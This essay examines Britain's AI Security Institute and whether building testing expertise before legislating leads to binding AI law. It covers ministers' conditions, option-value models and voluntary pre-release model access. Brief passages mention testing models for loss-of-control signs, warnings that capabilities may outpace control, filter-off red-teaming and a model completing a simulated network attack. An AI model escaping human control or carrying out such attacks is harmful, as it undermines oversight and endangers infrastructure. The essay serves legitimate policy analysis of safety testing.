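# Building state expertise before legislating on AI: the British approach and whether it leads to binding rules

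## The argument for building expertise before legislating

Under capacity-first sequencing, a state builds its own technical expertise and evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) before it passes binding rules. The United Kingdom took this course in 2023, when its government set up a public institute to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and put off any law on the companies that make them. The institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). It works with firms through voluntary arrangements that either side can end without legal penalty.

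Supporters argue that a government that understands AI will write better laws when it does legislate. Opponents reply that it may never legislate, because an arrangement that keeps everyone reasonably satisfied removes the pressure for a law. Ministers have promised legislation and then delayed it, so the dispute remains unresolved.

### How Britain came to have a testing institute

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government set out five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the means to contest a decision, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The Information Commissioner, for example, would continue to regulate the use of personal data, and the medicines regulator medical software. The principles had no legal force, and the policy did not rely on testing. Ministers reasoned that the danger of an AI system depends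 on where people use it, and that a sector's own regulator knows that setting best.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded this a year later in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's formal response to the white paper consultation, and gave a hypothetical example. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that a British supplier has built on a foreign developer's model, which was trained on biased employment records. A rejected applicant brings a discrimination claim. The law commonly holds the accountancy firm liable, or at most the supplier, but not the developer, who was best placed to deal with the bias. Such developers also did not fall neatly within any one regulator's remit.

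Ministers developed the institute alongside this scheme. During 2023 they formed a Foundation Model Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and turned it into AISI around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Viscount Camrose, then minister for AI, told peers on the Communications and Digital Select Committee that its purposes were to evaluate frontier systems, drive basic research on safety, and exchange information at home and abroad (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He also accepted that the government's emphasis had moved towards safety since the white paper.

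Parliament heard two different figures for AISI's budget within three weeks. On 8 November, Emran Mian, the civil servant in charge of digital technologies, told MPs that AISI had £100 million for that financial year and the next, or about £50 million a year, and that funding would continue at this level to the end of the decade. On 28 November, Camrose put it at about £65 million a year and £400 million in all. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the latest increase, an extra £120 million, but gave no period for the money, so an annual figure cannot be calculated. The AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, besides teams for policy, operations and strategy, and its website gave the same figure in October. In February 2023, the government's whole AI team had numbered around 20.

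AISI's place in Whitehall is less settled than its funding. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham abolished after he became Prime Minister in July 2026. In September, Koopman reported that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned (*Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026). AISI has probably moved to the centre of government, since the Cabinet Office announced its new vice-chair later that month (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

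Like any government office, AISI can recruit, spend, publish, advise ministers and sign agreements with companies. It is not a regulator and has no powers from an Act of Parliament, so it cannot demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected testers who found a dangerous capability to take up safety measures with the developer and work with the government's existing risk and regulatory bodies. It also said AISI would not declare any system "safe", because it was unclear whether available techniques could support such a verdict.

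### The case as its makers put it

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, gave the argument its best-known form on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, that they had incentives to build fast, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Such a worry would normally lead to regulation, but he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He gave two reasons. The first was a principle, a standing presumption in favour of innovation. The second was a lack of knowledge, since he suggested that nobody could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The government would therefore build the capability to evaluate models itself. City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reported that he gave the same two reasons when asked about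 regulation that day.

Ignorance is a temporary reason not to legislate, because an institute that does its job will gradually reduce it. The presumption in favour of innovation does not depend on knowledge, so a government that holds it could learn everything AISI has to teach and still prefer not to legislate.

Some experts rejected the premise that AI was poorly understood. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called it "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His objection is strong for uses such as automated hiring, whose harms researchers had studied for years, but weaker for frontier models. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that neither the government nor the developers could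 say before training what the next models would be able to do, and that developers were about to spend ten to a hundred times as much on them as on their predecessors.

Clifford and Mian gave the fullest defence of the policy in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), a week after the summit. Clifford saw two limits to letting companies test their own products. Companies lack national security agencies' knowledge of cyber and biological threats, and competition pushes them to spend less time testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival in chatbots, he said, but every month spent testing its next model would now be a month without sales. Mian added that evaluation was a young science, at the stage where the case for public funding is strongest.

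Mian's reason for not yet introducing a Bill differed from Sunak's. He said the government had "not yet seen evidence that regulators lack the powers" to deal with current harms, though he called the judgement finely balanced. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, doubted this. He said that with the technology changing so fast, it would be a bizarre coincidence if no regulator's powers needed adjusting, and he asked for the assessment behind the claim. Mian could not produce one for the Electoral Commission, the example Clark pressed hardest.

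But Mian was speaking mainly about the use of AI in areas such as medicine, finance and elections. Both witnesses accepted that there was a gap for frontier models and presented AISI as the way to fill it. The institute was therefore meant from the start both to prepare for a law on frontier models and to make the lack of one tolerable.

### The conditions for binding measures

In February 2024 the government went further than Sunak had. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured", and outlined what such action might look like in Britain. The few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems would have duties, which might cover transparency, risk management and corporate governance. An adjustable threshold would identify these developers, perhaps by combining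 the computing power used to train a model with its scores on tests of risky abilities. The department opposed acting at once, arguing that premature rules, even narrow ones, could miss the real risks, quickly become outdated or hold back innovation.

The same document contains the conditions under which ministers would move. They would consider binding measures or legislation only if:

- they had determined that "existing mitigations were no longer adequate";
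- they "had identified interventions that would mitigate risks in a targeted way";
- they were not "sufficiently confident" that all the relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- they judged that "risks could not be effectively mitigated using existing legal powers";
- they were confident, before legislating, that they could "significantly mitigate risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

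All of these conditions must be met, and for the most part meeting them commits ministers only to consider a law. They include no date or measurable threshold, and only the government judges whether they have been met. The burden of proof falls entirely on those who want legislation.

Under the department's specific conditions, binding law would replace voluntary measures only if those measures failed, however much the state had learned. Suppose AISI came to understand frontier models thoroughly and found serious risks in them, but also found that every developer kept its promises. The department's general statement would then support a law, because understanding had matured, but its specific conditions would not, because the voluntary measures were working. Ministers would also need to notice any failure, and much of what they know about developers' conduct comes from access that the developers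 grant.

The department warned that intense competition between companies made it important to watch whether they complied in any meaningful way, and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. It also warned that voluntary governance would become much harder if more firms reached the frontier.

### The argument as a chain of five links

Together, the speech, the evidence to MPs and the 2024 response amount to a theory of change, a stated chain of causes by which an action now is supposed to lead to a later result. The chain has five links.

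1. The state hires experts and gains access to models. For this to hold, a government has to attract people whom the companies also want, and firms have to open their models before release in a form that matches what the public will get. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that testing through a chatbot was the minimum for a model that would reach users as a chatbot, but that an open-source release called for tests on the full model. Mian said recruitment from universities and industry had gone better than officials feared.

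2. The experts produce evidence. Their tests have to measure what they are meant to measure, and the results have to arrive while the model still matters. Neither was secure in 2023. Much of the work that the taskforce showed at Bletchley had not been through peer review, as Mian acknowledged.

3. Officials turn the evidence into workable rules. A finding about one model has to become a duty that applies to many, with a threshold that settles whom it binds and a penalty that somebody can enforce. The department's own list of open questions in 2024 shows how much this involves: which risks to target, whether computing power is a useful proxy for danger, when a developer might have to pause, what new powers regulators would need. Testing helps with some of these. It has little to offer on others, such as how to divide legal liability between a developer and the businesses that build on its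 model.

4. Firms keep cooperating in the meantime. They have to gain more by taking part than by refusing, for as long as the learning lasts. At the summit nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models before release for the most extreme risks, but Clifford was frank that "they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The link also makes a demand on the state, which must not come to prize this cooperation so much that it avoids any law that might disturb it.

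5. Parliament passes the law. A government has to want one, judge its own conditions met and find room in the legislative programme. Clark reminded Mian that the King's Speech of the previous day, which sets out the Bills for a session, was the last before a general election, and that a measure missing from it would have to wait until 2025. No amount of expertise creates parliamentary time.

The argument depends on all five links holding, so a good record in hiring and testing leaves most of it unproved. If each link had an independent four-in-five chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only an illustration, and real links affect one another. A law could also come about in another way, such as after a serious accident.

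### Better, more feasible, more likely

Discussions of the British approach tend to merge three claims about waiting to legislate. The first is that waiting makes later rules better, meaning that they address real dangers, cost less and last longer. The second is that it makes them more feasible, because the state will have the staff, tests and thresholds to draft and enforce them. The third is that it makes Parliament more likely to pass a binding law than it would have been without the institute.

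Binding rules can be better, feasible or likely, and each can be true without the others. A legislature can act early and pass a law that nobody is equipped to enforce, so rules can be likely without being feasible. A state can also employ the best evaluators, know exactly what it would put in a statute, and never introduce one. Evidence that AISI's work is technically excellent is relevant to whether rules would be better and, if the work yields usable thresholds, whether they would be feasible. It has little bearing on whether rules are likely, which depends on the incentives of firms and ministers.

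Sunak argued only that building expertise first would lead to better rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology extended the argument to whether rules would be feasible when it gave AISI the task of informing the regulatory framework and building technical capability. In official statements, the government predicts that every country will eventually legislate, but does not explain why a testing institute would lead Britain to do so sooner.

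A voluntary arrangement could instead make binding law less likely by taking its place, which is called substitution. The strongest version of this argument doesn't assume bad faith. Ministers see new models early and can answer the charge that they are doing nothing. Companies stay free to release models and get some credit for letting the state examine them. The institute gets access that it might lose in a dispute over legislation. All of them have something to lose from a statute, while voters, who might gain from one, see a government that seems to be dealing with the issue. Because developers keep releasing new models, the understanding that was supposed to come before legislation is never complete, so the government always has a respectable reason to wait for the next round of tests.

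## When waiting to learn is worth its cost

Governments cannot expect to ever understand AI completely, so they have to decide how much they need to know before legislating and how much harm to risk while they learn more. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, first for wilderness and pollution and more recently for AI. Their answers depend heavily on which mistakes a society can undo.

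### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge of Aston University gave the best-known statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can still steer a young technology, but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

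Both halves of the dilemma arise from the technology's spread. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as firms build it into products, sell it widely and fit it into social and economic life. People come to depend on it during the same process, and businesses that have reorganised around it will resist anything that forces them to reorganise again.

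AISI is an attempt to ease the dilemma by testing models before release, so that some of the knowledge comes early. These tests can show whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but they are much less useful for working out what happens to schools once every pupil has access to one.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could easily correct, rather than waiting or trying to predict better. Genus and Stirling list several ways he saw to do this, including keeping more than one technical option available, preventing any one technology from becoming entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic. He accepted that flexibility usually means giving something up. He also thought that a society could avoid big mistakes by drawing on what it knew about similar past decisions, even if it knew little about the technology in question.

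His test applies to both sides of the British argument. A state that waits must be able to legislate late, even though firms and users have grown used to having no law, and a state that legislates early must be able to amend or repeal a law that turns out to be wrong.

### Option value, and two kinds of irreversibility

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, put a value on this sort of flexibility. They considered a proposal to develop a wilderness. Development is permanent, while the benefits of preservation are uncertain and will be better understood later. A planner who develops now cannot use that later knowledge. Preservation therefore deserves some weight beyond its expected benefits, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information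 gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The broader term, option value, covers any gain from keeping a decision open until more is known.

In the wilderness case, development is the irreversible act, so option value is a reason to restrict it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy would generally involve some restriction.

In *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to a company deciding whether to build a factory. A company that could never get its money back should not build merely because expected revenue exceeds the cost, because building now gives up the chance to see how the market develops. The same reasoning applied to a statute is close to Sunak's case for not rushing. Firms cannot recover what they spend on complying with a law, so the state should be fairly sure that the law is necessary before it imposes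 the expense.

Option value therefore favours waiting if the law is harder to undo than the harm, and acting early if the harm is harder to undo. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, wrote that the two irreversibilities "work in opposite directions", and used a small model to show how easily the better choice can change. In the model, a government can end emissions of a pollutant by spending $2 billion that it cannot recover. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so acting at once would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But in ten years the government will learn whether each ton does 50% less or 50% more damage than it now expects, with both outcomes equally likely. Waiting is better by $87 million, because half the time the government never has to spend the money.

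Pindyck then changed one assumption at a time. When he halved the rate at which the pollutant decays, so that the damage lasted longer, acting at once was better than waiting by $162 million. It was better by $98 million when he instead let the government recover 90 per cent of its costs by reversing the policy. Greater uncertainty favoured waiting, whose advantage rose to $506 million when the damage per ton could be either zero or twice the expected figure.

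In all these cases, Pindyck assumed that a government that waits will adopt the policy if the damage turns out to be high. This assumption is a natural simplification for an economist comparing adoption dates, but opponents of the British approach doubt it.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers and covers two periods. A new technology does severe harm with probability 0.3 and otherwise does none. Without a rule, severe harm costs 40 in each period. A rule prevents all of the harm and costs 10 in each period, even if the technology is harmless. At the end of the first period, everyone learns for certain whether the technology is harmful.

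Two probabilities represent the politics. Let c be the chance that a finding of severe harm leads to a law, and let r be the chance that Parliament repeals a law that proves unnecessary.

Suppose the state waits. In the first period the expected harm is 0.3 × 40 = 12. In the second period, a harmless technology costs nothing. A severe one costs 10 if Parliament legislates and 40 if it does not. The expected total is:

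12 + 0.3 × [10c + 40(1 − c)] = 24 − 9c

Suppose instead that the state legislates now. It pays 10 in the first period. If the technology proves severe, it keeps the law and pays another 10. If the technology proves harmless, it pays 10 again only if Parliament fails to repeal:

10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10(1 − r) = 20 − 7r

Waiting is cheaper when c is greater than (4 + 7r)/9.

| Chance that Parliament repeals a needless law (r) | Cost of legislating now | Waiting is cheaper if c exceeds |
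|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 18.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 14.75 | never cheaper |
| 1 | 13 | never cheaper |

If Parliament never repeals laws, waiting is better only if c is above 4/9. If repeal is certain, waiting is never better, because the mistake of legislating early then causes at most one period of needless compliance. The turning point is r = 5/7, or about 0.71.

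Waiting looks best when c is 1 and r is 0, where it costs 15, against 20 for legislating now. The state loses 2 by having no rule in the first period (expected harm of 12, against a cost of 10), and gains 7 in the second because it avoids the cost of a rule that has a 70 per cent chance of being useless. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the environmental economists' idea of option value relates to the one in Dixit and Pindyck's book. In this example, the environmental version corresponds to the 7, the value of the information alone, and Dixit and Pindyck's to the 5 left after subtracting the 2 lost by waiting.

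At the other extreme, c is 0 and waiting costs 24. Even though the experts have learned everything, the country is worse off than if it had legislated in ignorance. The economic case for learning first therefore depends on a political probability.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a related point about how firms should adopt AI when the technology is improving quickly. It compares deploying now, waiting, and running a pilot, which costs a little and teaches the firm something while leaving the larger decision open. Britain's institute is more like the pilot than like simple waiting. But the study, following earlier work on management, also cautions that postponing a decision creates a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose meanwhile, and a later decision that it will actually face. The British government's 2024 conditions for legislating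 do not meet the last requirement because they set no date.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want radical efforts to keep society's options open. A testing institute adds to those options only if ministers could use what it finds.

Supporters of the British approach could object that c is too narrow, because a severe finding might lead a developer to fix its model and stop the harm without any law. This is fair, so c can be read as the chance of any response that removes the harm at about the same cost. A voluntary fix counts in full only if it lasts through the second period and every relevant developer adopts it.

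In the example, if Parliament is equally good at correcting both kinds of mistake (c equals r), legislating now is the better choice, however good that is. Waiting is better only if Parliament is much more likely to pass a law that the evidence supports than to repeal one that the evidence has undermined. That may be true, because laws gain defenders, including the staff who enforce them and firms that have already paid to comply and would not want new competitors to avoid the expense. But firms that pay for a needless rule have a strong reason to campaign against it, while the people a new law would protect are often scattered and may not know they are in danger. A sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a set date unless Parliament renews it, would raise r. The evidence on c has to come from the British record since 2023 and from earlier schemes that began without a statute.

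If repeal were impossible and the chance of severe harm were below 0.25, waiting would be better than legislating now, even if Parliament never acted on a finding. Above 0.4, legislating now would be better even if Parliament always did. The answer depends on c, the chance that Parliament acts on a finding, only between those figures. People who disagree about the British approach may therefore disagree about the danger of AI rather than about Parliament, and somebody who thinks the danger is very low can favour waiting without the argument about learning.

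### Imperfect tests, slower learning and growing harm

The example favours waiting by assuming that the state learns the truth after one period. Suppose instead that testers detect severe harm in eight of ten severe cases and wrongly report it in one of ten harmless cases. Waiting then costs 24 − 6.5c. Legislating now costs 20 − 4.5r, since repeal is also less valuable when Parliament may act on a mistaken all-clear. With no chance of repeal, c must exceed 0.62, rather than 0.44, for waiting to cost less. If testers raise no false alarms but catch fewer than four in nine severe cases, waiting costs more than legislating now even if Parliament responds to every finding.

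The speed of learning may also depend on the law. Under a voluntary arrangement, the state sees only what firms choose to show it, whereas a statute could require them to hand over test results and report accidents. Suppose the voluntary route has a 60 per cent chance of settling the question by the end of the first period, a statute is certain to settle it by then, and ministers will not legislate without a finding. The expected loss from waiting is then 24 − 5.4c. If repeal is impossible, waiting is the better choice only when c exceeds 0.74. With an even chance of repeal, it is worse at every value of c.

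Ministers who say they must understand AI before they legislate assume they can learn enough without legal powers. If they need those powers to learn, learning first and legislating later no longer works. But a law could make learning harder. Firms might share less with a body that could punish them, and a law that kept models off the market would prevent anyone from observing them in ordinary use.

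The harm may also grow during the wait. If severe harm doubles to 80 in the second period, and a rule can still remove it for 10, waiting costs 36 − 21c. With no repeal, c then has to exceed 0.76 for waiting to be worthwhile. Raising c now reduces the cost of waiting by more than twice as much as before, because failing to legislate would leave twice as much severe harm in place.

The case for waiting is weaker still if a late law cannot remove all of the harm, which is the situation that concerned Collingridge. Suppose a quarter of the severe harm persists in the second period even if Parliament acts. The cost of waiting is then 24 − 6c, and c has to exceed two-thirds for waiting to be the better choice. If more than five-twelfths of the harm persists, waiting is worse whatever the value of c.

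Climate economists also weigh the speed of learning against the speed of damage. In an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a planner can cut emissions now or wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth extra expense when learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. This comparison is harder to make for AI, because researchers may learn a great deal about one generation of models just as developers replace it.

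### What the economic models of AI find

Economists have applied more elaborate versions of this reasoning to AI. Most ask how fast society should adopt the technology, not when Parliament should pass a law, and this difference affects what their results mean for Britain.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Their example is the use of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to reverse even if it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Damage rises in proportion to the technology's power, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

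They also assume that society learns simply as time passes. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the current belief that one will ever happen, however many sectors have switched. If λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). With their figures, a belief that starts at 20 per cent falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster.

In the simplest case, where both technologies have the same output at equal quality, a sector should switch when:

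Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, δ is the size of the damage relative to output, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens and the sector can't switch back, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

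This condition leads to gradual adoption, starting with the least dangerous sectors. Surprisingly, when potential damage is large, society should eventually adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. Faster growth increases the loss from being trapped, as g_N approaches ρ in the last term, while a short delay matters little to benefits that stretch far into the future. When damage is small relative to output, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though it should still be gradual.

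In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance of disaster, with an expected arrival time of 20 years if it comes. They also assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. These results are only as reliable as the inputs, about which Acemoglu and Lensman admit "a huge amount of uncertainty".

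Unregulated firms adopt the technology too soon because they count only the damage that falls on them. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this but requires detailed information, so the authors also consider a simpler rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the rest free. They prove that some such rule is always better than none, provided that firms in every sector ignore part of the damage. The regulator needs a rough idea of where the damage would be worst, but does not need to know whether the disaster is coming. Sunak's premise that a state must fully understand a technology before it can write sensible laws about it therefore looks too strong, although a rule with badly chosen sectors or a badly chosen date could still do more harm than good.

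In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society holds back the technology while it learns, whereas the British government held back legislation while firms kept releasing models. The model's results therefore support patience about adoption but don't directly support delaying regulation.

Joshua Gans (2024) argues that time alone does not reveal all of AI's harms, because some appear only when people use it. His paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), uses a two-period model in which the chance of discovering that AI is harmful equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. If adoption is reversible, full adoption can make sense even when it is expected to bring a loss at first. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and has a 30 per cent chance of also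 doing damage of 4. The expected loss in the first period is 0.2, but full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. If society values the second period at nine-tenths of the first, the 70 per cent chance of continuing safely is worth 0.63, which is more than the expected loss.

When adoption is irreversible, Gans's results depend on what the planner believed at the start. An optimist, who would have adopted anyway, slows down in case bad news arrives. A pessimist, who would not have adopted at all, may allow limited adoption in order to learn. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers discover harm without anyone adopting the technology. In that case, the chance to learn never justifies faster adoption, and it justifies delay only for an optimist facing an irreversible choice.

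AISI's pre-release tests are a form of lab learning, so their value depends on how well laboratory findings carry over to ordinary use. Gans thinks they carry over well when a product behaves much the same in both settings, citing drugs, medical treatments and building codes. They carry over badly when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour in response to the product. His case against delay is therefore strong for effects on education or social media, but weaker for the cyber and biological threats that Clifford gave MPs as a reason for the state to do its own testing. Gans set aside catastrophic risks and concentrated on harms such as job losses and misinformation, which resemble those of earlier information technology.

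*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies a regulator that cannot observe how dangerous developers believe their own systems to be. A tax on harm does not give the best outcome in this case, partly because developers and the regulator disagree about the risks. The paper proposes a two-stage decision. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires experiments in a restricted setting. If it requires experiments, it then uses the results to decide between public release and withdrawal. AISI can carry out only the experiments, and only when a developer agrees.

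A more recent model, in Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), combines learning from use with learning from time. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but may care less about harm to others or gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best policy in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however far its interests diverge from the public's, is a cap on the technology's scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns.

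The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose itself, which is the best it can do if the firm has no private information. If the firm knows more, it can still go slower than the cap. A firm that does so sees value in waiting for possible bad news, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that its caution never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own plan would. Society can therefore benefit from the firm's extra knowledge without trusting its judgement about when to speed up.

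They also ask whether the regulator would carry out its plan when the time came. Promises about future regulation can fail because a firm changes its behaviour to influence the next rule, or because a regulator loses its reason to enforce a limit once the technology has grown. Of the policies with the best worst-case result, the adjustable cap is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon for a better one.

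That is the closest any of these models comes to c, and it covers only part of what c stands for. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator has the same goals in every period, and their model leaves out lost elections, shortages of parliamentary time and the fear of driving a developer abroad. A real government might give up a cap for any of these reasons, but the last cap would remain in force until it decided to do so. If a government has put off legislating, firms stay unregulated without any further decision.

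## How an institute without legal powers gets expertise and access to models

Waiting to legislate is worthwhile only if the state learns something in the meantime. AISI cannot require developers to share their models, so it has to offer them something in return for access. By the summer of 2026, three leading developers were regularly giving it their models before release. In September, two of them reportedly held models back, apparently because the White House had asked them to.

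### What each side gives

Developers test their own models but have reasons to want a second opinion. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for a British defence think tank, points out that pace and commercial pressure can leave even a well-meaning developer with blind spots. An outside tester can check the developer's results, try different methods, or supply skills it lacks. AISI can also offer national security knowledge, which Clifford told MPs companies lack.

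AISI tests models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological and chemical weapons, and for signs that people could lose control of them. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July that AISI helps the companies improve their safeguards and shares what it learns with national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, hearing transcript, 2026). A developer that receives a private report can fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. Even if the developer does nothing, the security centre can start protecting vital infrastructure against what the model can do.

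In return, developers provide early versions of their models, some access beyond what a customer gets, and time. Hurel and her co-authors distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, a tester can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internal workings, such as the scores the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and the developer's documents. Separately, a developer can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so that a tester can find out what an attacker could do after getting past them. Tests with the filters on show whether they stop the attacks tried so far.

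Deeper access to a model makes tests more informative, but it also makes a leak more damaging. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the test ends. Google funded their work, which covers private evaluators but not government ones, so it is better evidence of developers' concerns than of the terms on which AISI gets access. But the same concerns would apply to any outside tester, and an institute with poor security could not expect much access.

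Time is often the scarcest of the three. Outsiders usually test a version still in development, and the developer can change the model or its filters until launch. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained at the July hearing that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was compressed. Narayan denied that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and pointed to its results in the companies' safety documents. Both could be right, since AISI can test a model at length without seeing the version the public will use.

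A developer can refuse access, limit it, launch before the tests finish or ignore the results. AISI does not have to publish its findings or test every model it is offered.

The arrangement also involves secrecy. Asked in a parliamentary question which companies had given AISI their latest models, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 14 January, that the government gave no "running commentary" on access because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that AISI would publish results where it could. Developers may share more on these terms, but they also risk less by refusing, because the public will usually hear of a refusal only if the company, an official or a journalist reveals it.

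### How AISI attracted its staff

AISI competes for staff with frontier AI companies, which pay far more. Its job advertisements in 2024 and 2025 offered technical staff between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year, made up of a civil service salary and an allowance for scarce skills. That is high for the British government, and it meant that researchers who had other reasons to work there could afford to move. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, now the vice-chair, had worked at OpenAI.

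Freedom was another reason to join AISI, which presented itself to applicants as a start-up inside government where researchers could choose problems and publish work without having a product to sell. Its staff also needed computing power, which universities often lack. The government promised them priority on Isambard-AI, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described as a future rival to Europe's most powerful AI supercomputers.

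Political backing also mattered, because it gave recruits some hope that ministers would read their work. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister when he ran the original taskforce. Three years and two changes of Prime Minister later, AISI could still get the Prime Minister's attention. It wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 to warn that AI capabilities might outpace people's ability to control them, and he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Burnham also gave Sunak credit for founding the institute.

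AISI's recruitment and its access to models depend on each other. Few jobs outside the companies let a researcher examine an unreleased frontier model with its filters off, so early access helps AISI to hire. Good staff, in turn, give developers a reason to grant that access. If developers stopped sharing models, some of the best testers would have less reason to stay, and AISI would then have less to offer developers in return for access.

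The companies can also hire people away from government. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in a letter of 4 September that Clifford had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford was never on AISI's testing staff, but he had been one of the main defenders of the voluntary approach.

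### From Bletchley to the summer of 2026

The Bletchley understanding of November 2023 was a summit statement, not a contract, and developers soon fell short of it. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release evaluation. Rowe's *MPs on AI* recounts that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish its reasons. Narayan's answer of January 2026 took the opposite approach.

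Access improved later in 2024. AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In an earlier written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) said that AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025. That total includes tests done both before and after release, so it does not show how often developers gave early access. The question had asked the government to assess how mandatory testing would affect public safety, but the answer did not include an assessment.

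In April 2026 AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at hacking. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate (the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent), but they showed that a model could now carry out the whole attack, which is the kind of finding the government created AISI to make.

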